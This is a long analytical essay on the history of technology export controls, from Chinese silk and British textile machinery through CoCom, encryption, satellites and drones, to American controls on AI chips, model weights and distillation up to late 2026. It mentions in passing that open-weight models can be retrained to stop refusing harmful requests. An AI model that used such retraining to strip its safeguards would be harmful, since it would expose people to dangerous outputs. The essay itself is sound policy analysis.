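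Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the podcast, thinks Washington should have sought China's help in 2022 instead of cutting off its supply of advanced chips. He wants the two countries to agree to stop the release of dangerous open-weight models and to offer AI to everyone else on safe terms, much as the NPT offered nuclear power. McGuire replies that Biden's officials considered working with China and rejected it. They thought they could keep a large American lead, and they believed Beijing saw arms control as a trick that had helped America win the cold war. He adds that a shared interest in stopping AI-made biological weapons doesn't require selling China the best chips.

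McGuire also reminds Mallaby that China did not join the NPT until 1992. By then it had been a nuclear power for 28 years and had little to gain from other countries getting the bomb. If China follows the same course with AI, it will become more willing to help contain the technology as it catches up, but American controls are meant to stop it from catching up.

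## Textile machines, computers, encryption and satellites: controls on commercial technology

Private customers don't buy atomic bombs, but they do buy textile machines, computers and satellites. AI has the same kind of market.

### Silk

Chinese silk-making is the best example of a commercial secret that lasted for centuries. According to tradition, emperors threatened death to anyone who took silkworm eggs out of the country, although there is little evidence that any one law lasted so long. Romans were buying silk by the first century BC without knowing how anyone made it. Pliny the Elder thought people combed it off the leaves of trees. Around 552 AD, according to the historian Procopius, some monks who had lived in the East told the emperor Justinian about the worms and offered to fetch their eggs. Justinian accepted because he was tired of paying Persian middlemen. People around the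 Mediterranean had worn silk for some 600 years before they could make it.

The secret of making silk lasted longest in the places furthest from China. Korea and Japan were raising silkworms centuries before Constantinople was. People couldn't tell from finished cloth that an insect had made the thread, the eggs had to survive a journey of many months, and few travellers covered the whole route. Few modern products are protected in these ways, and even silk's secret ended in the Mediterranean after one successful trip.

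### Britain's artisans and machines

Britain tried to protect machines that a good mechanic could copy. A law of 1718 made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad. Over the next eighty years, Parliament extended its controls to textile tools, cotton and linen machinery, metalworking equipment, and the gear for making paper, glass, pottery and leather, according to *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977). In 1799 it extended the recruiting ban to coal miners. During the Napoleonic wars, a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison, and an artisan who emigrated could lose his nationality and property.

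Historians have traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France anyway between 1710 and 1800. One of them, John Holker, had fled Britain as a rebel soldier and became a senior adviser to the French government. He brought over workers from his native Lancashire and, before his death in 1786, introduced two British spinning machines of the 1760s, the jenny and the water frame. Samuel Slater, who had managed a cotton mill in Derbyshire, sailed to the United States in 1789, having memorized the design of the water frame. He had machines spinning in Rhode Island the next year, about two decades after the British patent.

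Smugglers also got machines out of the country by hiding them in parcels and sending them to small ports like Rye, where fishermen took them across the Channel. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's article, recounts that people illegally loaded heavy machinery at the larger ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Officials could not easily tell a skilled artisan from a labourer at the dockside. Jeremy studied the records of the Board of Trade, which did much to coordinate the policy, and concluded that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, however ingenious the officials were.

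Despite all this, Britain kept a long lead. When the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud visited Wales in 1817, British iron-making was probably about 35 years ahead of French. Ironworks owners showed him round, and he then hired some fifty British workers, although this was still illegal. A decade later, he told a French government inquiry that his French workers, hired in their early twenties, still burned more fuel and wasted more iron than the British. He expected their children to do as well as the British if they learned the work from childhood. France needed years to catch up even with the method and British teachers, so Britain's lead probably owed more to the skill of its workforce than to its laws.

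The bans also did harm at home. Artisans who had gone abroad were afraid to return, and machine makers lost foreign orders to whoever copied their designs. In 1824 Parliament let artisans emigrate freely but kept the ban on exporting machines, mainly because textile manufacturers feared foreign competition. The MP Joseph Hume argued that exporting the machines and keeping the workers would make more sense. Another MP said in 1826 that when smugglers did not get a machine out, they got the workers out instead, according to *Exportation of Machinery* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

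Britain banned exports of machinery, but from 1825 the Board of Trade licensed exceptions case by case. By 1843 it had received 2,098 applications and refused only a tenth of them. Parliament repealed the ban that year, when foreign workshops were already making good machines and British machine makers wanted to sell abroad.

### CoCom and the Toshiba sale

The Western allies had much better customs services and spies in the cold war than Britain had in 1800. CoCom, their export control committee, met in Paris from 1949 to 1994 and grew to seventeen members, including Japan and most of NATO. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) traces its purpose to NATO's decision to put the quality of its forces first from 1952, because it could not match the Warsaw Pact's numbers. An alliance that relies on better technology has to keep inventing and keep its enemy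 from acquiring its inventions.

CoCom's worst known failure involved submarine propellers, which are quieter when their surfaces are very smooth. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to sell four milling machines to a Soviet trading organisation for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could cut a propeller 30 feet across while moving along nine axes at once, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). CoCom banned the export of machines that could move along more than two. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model to a civilian plant. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and gave its own government a matching account. Its staff then restored the machines' full abilities in Leningrad, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The second sale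 was of four smaller machines, which were described as drills.

Some Toshiba employees justified the sale by saying that other countries were breaking the rules too, and there was evidence for this. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Most of the governments concerned ignored Norway's requests for help.

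Toshiba Machine suffered mostly through lost trade and a damaged reputation. A Tokyo court fined it about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences, but only for supplying parts and software, because the time limit for prosecuting the machine sales had passed (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). A one-year ban on trade with communist countries cost the company far more, perhaps $100 million.

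Nobody knows how much the sale helped the Soviet navy. Estimates of the damage run from $1 billion to $100 billion, and American officials contradicted one another about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the machines arrived. A CIA officer who worked on the case wrote in *The Toshiba Case* (1990) that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for more spending on submarines. Some members of Congress used them to attack Japan over trade. The larger damage estimates came out of those disputes and deserve little trust.

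### What went wrong with CoCom

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025) in the Texas National Security Review, is the fullest recent assessment of CoCom as a precedent. It compares CoCom's history with American controls on China since Trump's first term, drawing on declassified documents, earlier histories, and interviews with former officials and industry executives. Comparing two cases can show how controls fail, but it can't measure how much difference they made.

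Lists of banned goods tend to grow. American officials started with goods of clear military value. Because civilian industry supports an army, they later wanted to control the know-how behind broad fields such as computing. Presidents added oil and gas equipment to punish Soviet behaviour, and members of Congress attacked anyone who seemed soft. By the 1980s the Pentagon was defending controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Britain's list of workers barred from emigrating had grown in much the same way, from textile workers to coal miners.

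Long control lists are harder to enforce, and the Soviet Union worked hard to evade them. By the early 1980s the KGB had about 1,000 agents collecting foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about three quarters of the militarily important Western technology in Soviet hands. CoCom also allowed exceptions, which grew to thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s.

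Allies also disagreed over controls. In the early 1980s the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline by applying its own law to goods they made outside America. Margaret Thatcher, normally a firm supporter of the United States, said "we have been deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their companies to ignore the American order.

Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to work less well than those on the Soviet Union did, because China trades heavily with all the allies whose help Washington needs, and its firms are much better than Soviet firms were at using the technology they get. The first point is hard to dispute. The second rests partly on the idea that controls spur Chinese innovation, which is hard to test because China was already spending heavily on its own technology before the controls.

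Their account also shows that controls can be tightened again after they loosen. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s with a narrow list, loosened in the 1970s, and tightened again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. After the Toshiba scandal, Japan raised its maximum prison sentence for illegal exports to five years. CoCom closed mainly because the Soviet bloc had collapsed.

### Did CoCom slow Soviet computing?

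In 1985 the CIA estimated that the American lead ranged from three years in computer memory to more than ten in fast magnetic storage. Its *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) judged that the Soviets were four to six years behind in microprocessors, the chips that run a computer, and would probably fall further behind. Much of the American lead had causes other than export controls. The CIA blamed central planning, production quotas, secrecy that kept engineers from learning what colleagues were doing, and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information.

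A factory at Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, shows how little a legal purchase could achieve. A Japanese company built it to make a kind of computer memory and handed it over in December 1976, with documents detailed enough for the Soviets to build copies. The company stopped making that kind of memory the same year. The factory was planned to produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first eighteen months because the Soviet metals were poor.

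Soviet organisations also competed for the computers that spies and smugglers brought in. Using Soviet archives, Galeev and Sastry found in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic committee might all want the same IBM machine.

Some evidence suggests that controls added to the delay. In 1985 the Soviets wanted to buy a complete computer factory from a Western company, and the CIA called CoCom's rules a major obstacle because the deal would include restricted equipment for making fast microprocessors. The agency thought such a purchase could narrow a gap, at least for a time. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control effort and so had an obvious interest in showing that it worked, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson, an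 economist who studied Soviet imports of technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

Using documents from a Soviet defector, however, the Pentagon calculated that the Soviet collection effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The later figure matches the CIA's 1985 estimate for microprocessors, but the two agencies disagreed about the trend. In 1990 a US National Academies panel still found the Soviets five to ten years behind in most key areas, despite everything they had stolen (*Finding Common Ground*, 1991).

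Theft may have done so little because the Soviets needed chips in large quantities. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000 chips. Spies could steal a design to copy or enough chips to guide a missile, but not enough chips to equip an economy. CoCom probably did the most good when it stopped the sale of whole factories, and the least when the Soviets needed only a few examples.

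The cost of the controls is also disputed. An earlier academies panel estimated that they cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The Pentagon argued that lifting them would be more expensive. Its studies found that free access to the denied technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that America would have to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel questioned those numbers, and the Pentagon declined to show its supporting data. Both estimates depend on guesses about what would have been sold or built without the controls.

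To keep its allies in CoCom, the United States let them sell some computers to the East. Cain's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how Britain, for example, could export its slower machines. By the end of the 1980s Taiwan and South Korea, which were not members, were making personal computers that the Soviets could buy legally. CoCom stopped controlling most personal computers in 1990. The National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) made a similar point about faster machines, which were hard to control because leading-edge technology became ordinary within a few years.

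### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States long treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it. The government wanted American intelligence to be able to keep reading foreign communications. In practice, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits (40 ones and zeros).

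A key of 40 bits has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many guesses. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with spare time on about 120 computers. At the same speed, and ignoring differences between ciphers, a 56-bit key would have taken him some 1,400 years. (Faster equipment soon changed that. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000.)

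In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary users strong encryption. Someone put it on the internet, and it spread abroad within days. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for nearly three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed matter. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and legally rebuilt the program outside the United States.

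In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would give telephones strong encryption, but two government agencies would hold copies of the keys, which police could use with a court's permission. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt, and many Americans disliked the idea too. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at the telephone company AT&T, showed that a user could bypass the part of the system that gave the government access. Hardly anyone outside government bought the chips.

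Encryption controls also faced a free speech challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that computer code was speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The case never produced a final ruling, but it made the controls much riskier to defend.

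The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department, and it allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998, and in January 2000 it let companies sell ordinary products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a single review. *Mind the Gap*, a paper on military uses of AI, presents this as the end of a decades-long debate. Commercial pressure mattered as much as the debate. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999, so American firms were losing sales of products that anyone could buy elsewhere.

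Defenders of the rules wanted to keep strong encryption out of everyday products, and never expected to stop an expert with a copy of PGP. They succeeded for several years, since the standard foreign versions of web browsers had 40-bit keys until the end of the 1990s. But in 2015 researchers found that many websites, including the National Security Agency's own, still accepted the weak ciphers, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

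### Satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. Engineers from the satellite's maker, Loral, and from its competitor Hughes helped review the accident, and a congressional committee later concluded that they had taught the Chinese things that could also improve missiles. Loral, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, later paid $52 million in settlements. Congress moved commercial satellites back to the State Department's weapons list from March 1999. The rules for that list, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), covered satellite parts as well as whole satellites, and they applied to any foreign product that contained an American part.

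European manufacturers had a reason to stop using American parts. The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, designed an "ITAR-free" satellite, and from 2005 several of these flew on Chinese rockets. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex settled a case over electronic parts it had exported without the right licences, some of which had ended up in the "ITAR-free" satellites. Thales Alenia then dropped the line.

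American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the fall to the controls, but this explanation is probably too simple. 1998 was an unusually good year because American firms were building and launching dozens of satellites for new satellite phone networks. The bubble in telecommunications shares burst soon afterwards, and European manufacturers were merging into stronger competitors. The share also depends on whether the count includes satellites for the American military, which foreign firms could not compete to build. American companies surely lost some orders because of the controls, but nobody has shown that the controls caused the whole fall of 22 points.

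Many of the best-known critics had an interest in the outcome or had long opposed the controls. Trade associations represented firms that would gain from looser rules. James Lewis worked at CSIS, a think tank that takes money from aerospace companies. He had worked on high-technology exports at the State and Commerce Departments, and had long argued that export controls hurt American industry without stopping China. None of this makes the critics wrong, and European engineers were in fact removing American parts.

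Defenders answer that Congress wanted to stop Americans from helping Chinese rocket makers, and that this justified the loss of market share. The law partly succeeded. American companies stopped launching their satellites on Chinese rockets, and because most other Western satellites contained American parts, China lost nearly all its foreign launch customers for about six years. But China kept improving its rockets, which had no failures from late 1996 until 2009. It also began selling complete satellites, including one it launched for Nigeria in 2007.

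In January 2013 Congress let the president loosen the rules. Most commercial satellites and parts returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, but the ban on sending them to China stayed.

### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western governments set up in 1987, is an informal agreement to limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest category covers anything unmanned that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all sales of these systems. Large drones fell into the same category when they appeared. The United States sold armed drones to very few allies and never approved Turkey's requests for drones to use against Kurdish militants.

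The Turkish company Baykar built its own drone, the TB2, and tested an armed version in 2015, about fourteen years after the first American drone strikes. The TB2 carries roughly 150 kilograms, well below the threshold for the regime's strictest controls. It helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020 and Ukraine resist the first Russian advances in 2022, and Baykar has sold it to more than thirty countries. China, which never joined the regime, sold armed drones to buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

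Turkey's drone makers had started work before the American refusals, so the refusals were not the only cause of their success. Supporters of the regime can also argue that it was really aimed at ballistic missiles, whose spread it probably helped to slow. But a buyer refused a big American drone could soon get a smaller one from a seller who asked fewer questions. The United States loosened its interpretation of the rules in 2020 and again in 2025, partly to win back sales.

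In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the cameras that Turkey's TB2 drone used to aim its weapons, after reports that Azerbaijan was using the drones in its war. Within weeks Baykar, the drone's maker, was testing a Turkish camera that was already in development. Canada lifted its restrictions in 2024, after Turkey approved Sweden's membership of NATO.

### Knowledge, machines and components

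Controls on knowledge had the least effect once one capable person had left or published, though silk was the ancient exception. A rival that obtained machines could make the product without knowing how to build or maintain the machines, which is why Soviet factories with Western equipment still fell behind. Withholding a component can stop a foreign product quickly, but the buyer then knows which part to replace. How long that takes depends on the part. Replacing a camera took weeks, but European satellite makers never entirely managed without American electronics.

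| Thing controlled | Case | Main way out | How long it held | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Chinese silk-making | Monks brought eggs to Constantinople | About 600 years in the Mediterranean, much less in Korea and Japan | Buyers made their own |
| Knowledge | British artisans, 1718–1824 | Emigration | Leaked throughout | Parliament repealed the ban |
| Knowledge | American encryption, to 2000 | Internet, printed books, foreign programmers | Days for PGP, several years for web browsers | Washington dropped most limits |
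| Machine | British textile machinery, to 1843 | Smuggling and memorised designs | About 20 years for water-powered spinning in America | Parliament repealed the ban |
| Machine | Computers and chip factories for the Soviet bloc, 1949–94 | Spying, illegal sales, third countries | Soviets 3 to 10 years behind in 1985, partly because of controls | CoCom closed after the cold war |
| Machine | Milling machines for Soviet propellers | False export papers | Already leaking before the Toshiba sale | Stiffer penalties in Japan |
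| Machine | Large armed drones | Turkish and Chinese manufacturers | About 14 years for Turkey | Washington loosened its rules |
| Component | American satellite parts, 1999–2014 | European redesign | About 6 years for Chinese launches | Looser rules, except for China |
| Component | Canadian drone cameras, 2020–24 | Turkish replacement | Weeks | Canada lifted its restrictions |

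## AI chips, model weights and copied models

Developers train an AI model on thousands of chips, store the result as a file of numbers, and then let customers ask the model questions. A government can guard the chips, the file or the answers. Chips are by far the easiest to guard, so American policy has concentrated on them.

### Why chips are the easiest point of control

Customs officers can count chips, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits. A country that wants to compete in AI needs huge numbers of chips, so stealing a handful would help it little, just as stolen microprocessors did little for the Soviet economy under CoCom's export controls.

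The US government can even control chips that no American company makes. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that officials found the method in 2020, when the first Trump administration wanted to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. They claimed authority over any chip made using American technology, which every advanced chip factory relies on. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Biden's officials applied the same idea to all of China. They expected AI to keep improving as developers used more computing power, though McGuire thought this was likely, not certain.

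Chinese factories can't yet replace the missing chips. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects this shortage to ease by 2030, but thinks Huawei's chips will still trail Nvidia's by three to four years.

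The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put Huawei at 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, falling to 2 per cent in 2027, even assuming that Huawei made twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects Huawei to make only 1 to 2 per cent as much computing power as the United States in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. Some of these estimates come from people who want to keep the export controls, but the different methods give fairly similar results.

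Software also holds back Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programs that run on them as buggy, unstable and badly documented. Developers can train models on these chips, but they pay more to do it.

### From a ban to licences and back

American policy has changed direction several times since 2022. The H20 and H200 in the table are Nvidia chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within the American limits.

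| Date | American rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | Licences for advanced chips going to China | Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell outside the rule |
| Oct 2023 | Tighter limits, which also covered chips sent elsewhere for Chinese companies | Chinese companies rented chips in South-East Asia |
| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for most of the world | The Trump administration declined to enforce it |
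| Apr 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Washington reversed this in July, and Beijing then restricted H20 imports |
| Jan 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Beijing let few of them in |
| Nov 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped its licensed sales to China |

The Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these. Biden's officials issued it in their last days in office. It would have made friendly countries ask permission for large orders so that fewer chips could reach China through them. A customer could have bought roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of advanced models.

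Trump loosened chip export controls in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports could not exceed half of what American customers received, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and Nvidia had to pay a 25 per cent tariff on chips that passed through the country. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that shutting American firms out of China would only help their Chinese competitors.

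Beijing then did most of the restricting. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, and that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had got through. On 17 November Nvidia confirmed, without giving a reason, that it no longer shipped these chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

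Beijing has left 600,000 good chips in Hong Kong, which suggests that it cares more about giving Chinese chipmakers a market than about having the best possible AI models this year. James Lewis, the long-standing critic of the satellite controls, argues in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that American limits on fast processors in the 1990s encouraged China to build its own chip industry. He adds that buyers got round the limits by combining weaker chips, and he expects the present controls to end the same way. But Xi was pursuing self-sufficiency in technology well before 2022, so the controls probably sped up a policy that China already had.

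The November rule covers foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Since 2023, Nvidia's customers had been barred from sending advanced chips to a third country for a Chinese company, but it was unclear whether a data centre there could rent a Chinese company time on its own chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The seller must find out who the data centre's customers are, and if the data centre won't say, officials will presume the seller knew it would exceed that limit.

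The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to those four countries and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own designs made in foreign factories. The rule formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. It maintains that renting computing capacity to Chinese companies already broke the 2023 rules. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS had also backed a bill in Congress to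 give it the power to restrict such rentals.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. McGuire pointed out earlier in 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek could train a model entirely on Amazon's or Microsoft's computers without breaking any law. Some officials saw an advantage in this, because the US government could order an American company to cut off a customer. But it would first have to know which customers were Chinese, and a developer can use a front company to conceal its identity.

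### What got through anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, about a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two calculations to make this estimate. The first used indictments and press investigations of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains to smugglers, usually through middlemen. It allowed for false allegations and undetected cases, and gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sold, and gave about 700,000. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 per cent.

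The known cases are less certain than they look. Nearly 40 per cent of the computing power in them comes from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 50,000 chips missing. Nvidia has since said it found "substantially" all of them, Grunewald reports, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that none of these chips reached China, but if Nvidia is right, the best estimate should come down a little.

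Trade records provide a separate check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' records of their trade often differ, but seldom by a factor of six.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate, reporting in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* calculates that this could mean 1.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips or 2.1 million of the older H200s, if the figure covers only the chips' own power. If it also includes cooling and the rest of the data centre, the number of chips could be about half as large. SemiAnalysis hasn't explained the conversion,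 so its estimate is hard to compare with Epoch AI's.

Smuggling on this scale is embarrassing for the people who run the controls, but it has not closed the gap in computing power. If 660,000 H100s were a third of China's computing power, China had the equivalent of about 2 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's total alone at about 5 million. The computing power of new AI chips doubles every nine months, so smugglers have to double their deliveries just as fast to keep supplying the same share. Epoch AI found that in the third quarter of 2026 the American company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, three times the estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025.

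Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. An H200 has about as much computing power as an H100, so the chips held in Hong Kong had almost as much in total as Epoch AI's estimate for all the smuggled chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump said in November that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips, the much stronger generation after the H200, in two or three years.

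### Why nobody can recall a model's weights

A chip can be in only one place, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice.

Publishing the file has the same effect on a larger scale. If the developer later discovers that the model helps people make a pathogen, it can ask everyone to delete their copies, but only law-abiding users will. Users can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

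Anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it, but not many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model. Two ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough, and a criminal group could rent them. The United States designed its export controls to keep China from getting hundreds of thousands of chips, not to stop orders this small.

The US government can still order a company to withhold its models, as it did in June 2026. But such an order doesn't bind Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

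### How many months behind

The Chinese lag is therefore also a rough guide to how long it takes before anyone can download a model that matches the American frontier. In January 2026, Epoch AI published one of the few measurements of this lag with a clear method. It combined scores from many tests into one index and measured how long a Chinese model took to match each new American high. Since 2023 the average had been seven months, ranging from four to fourteen.

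This method covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses any that companies keep to themselves. Test scores may also overstate the abilities of models that a developer trains to do well on tests.

Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, told McGuire that the gap was three to six months. In June, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, he put it at eight months. He didn't explain how he reached either figure, so the change doesn't show that the gap had grown.

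Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the best American model's score 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese model's, according to *US vs China*, an online dashboard. The dashboard presents the gap as closing, and it is far smaller than in 2023. But Abiri cited a Stanford figure of 1.7 per cent for early 2025, so the gap may have stopped narrowing since then. Converting these points into months would require knowing how fast scores rise.

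The lag may also be much shorter for one ability than the average across many. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026), an opinion article by an economist, reports that a Chinese developer released a model in June that might equal the cyber security ability of Anthropic's Mythos, which was announced in April. The developer reportedly trained its model on Chinese chips, which would be bad news for chip controls if true. But Mallaby, speaking the same month, thought that China had yet to match Mythos. His estimate of an eight-month lag would put a Chinese equivalent at about December 2026.

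McGuire expects the lag to grow as frontier models need more chips. He wasn't surprised that DeepSeek made a good model in early 2025, because a moderately advanced one needed relatively few chips then. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a November report by the American broadcaster CNBC that tighter limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with little reason to advertise the success of American controls.

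China may stop publishing its best models in any case. Jamison cites reports from the summer of 2026 that Beijing was considering tighter export limits, which would give foreigners its most advanced AI only under restrictive conditions. He thinks this would reduce China's influence and urges Washington to spread American models more widely. Beijing would be acting in its own interest, but the limits would achieve part of what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted from an international ban on publishing dangerous weights. Poorer countries that build on free Chinese models would lose the next generation of them, though models that Chinese companies have already published would stay in circulation.

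### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation gets around controls on chips and weights because a developer needs only the stronger model's answers. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used a second OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used the examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

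Once the American model has solved a hard problem, the Chinese team can reuse the answer as often as it likes. This saves computing power, which Chinese developers are short of. A company that sells access to its model can't easily stop a project that needs only 5,000 answers, because a single customer could collect them without attracting attention. It is more likely to notice a rival that sends millions of questions through many accounts.

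On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers everywhere use it, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict by contract the use of their models' answers to build competing systems. American officials had raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete.

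An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who knew how Chinese developers worked called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American officials have a reason to favor the first explanation, because if China caught up by copying, they can argue that chip controls worked and that a separate leak needs closing. Chinese developers, in turn, would like credit for their own work. Neither side has published a measurement, so distillation's share of China's progress is unknown.

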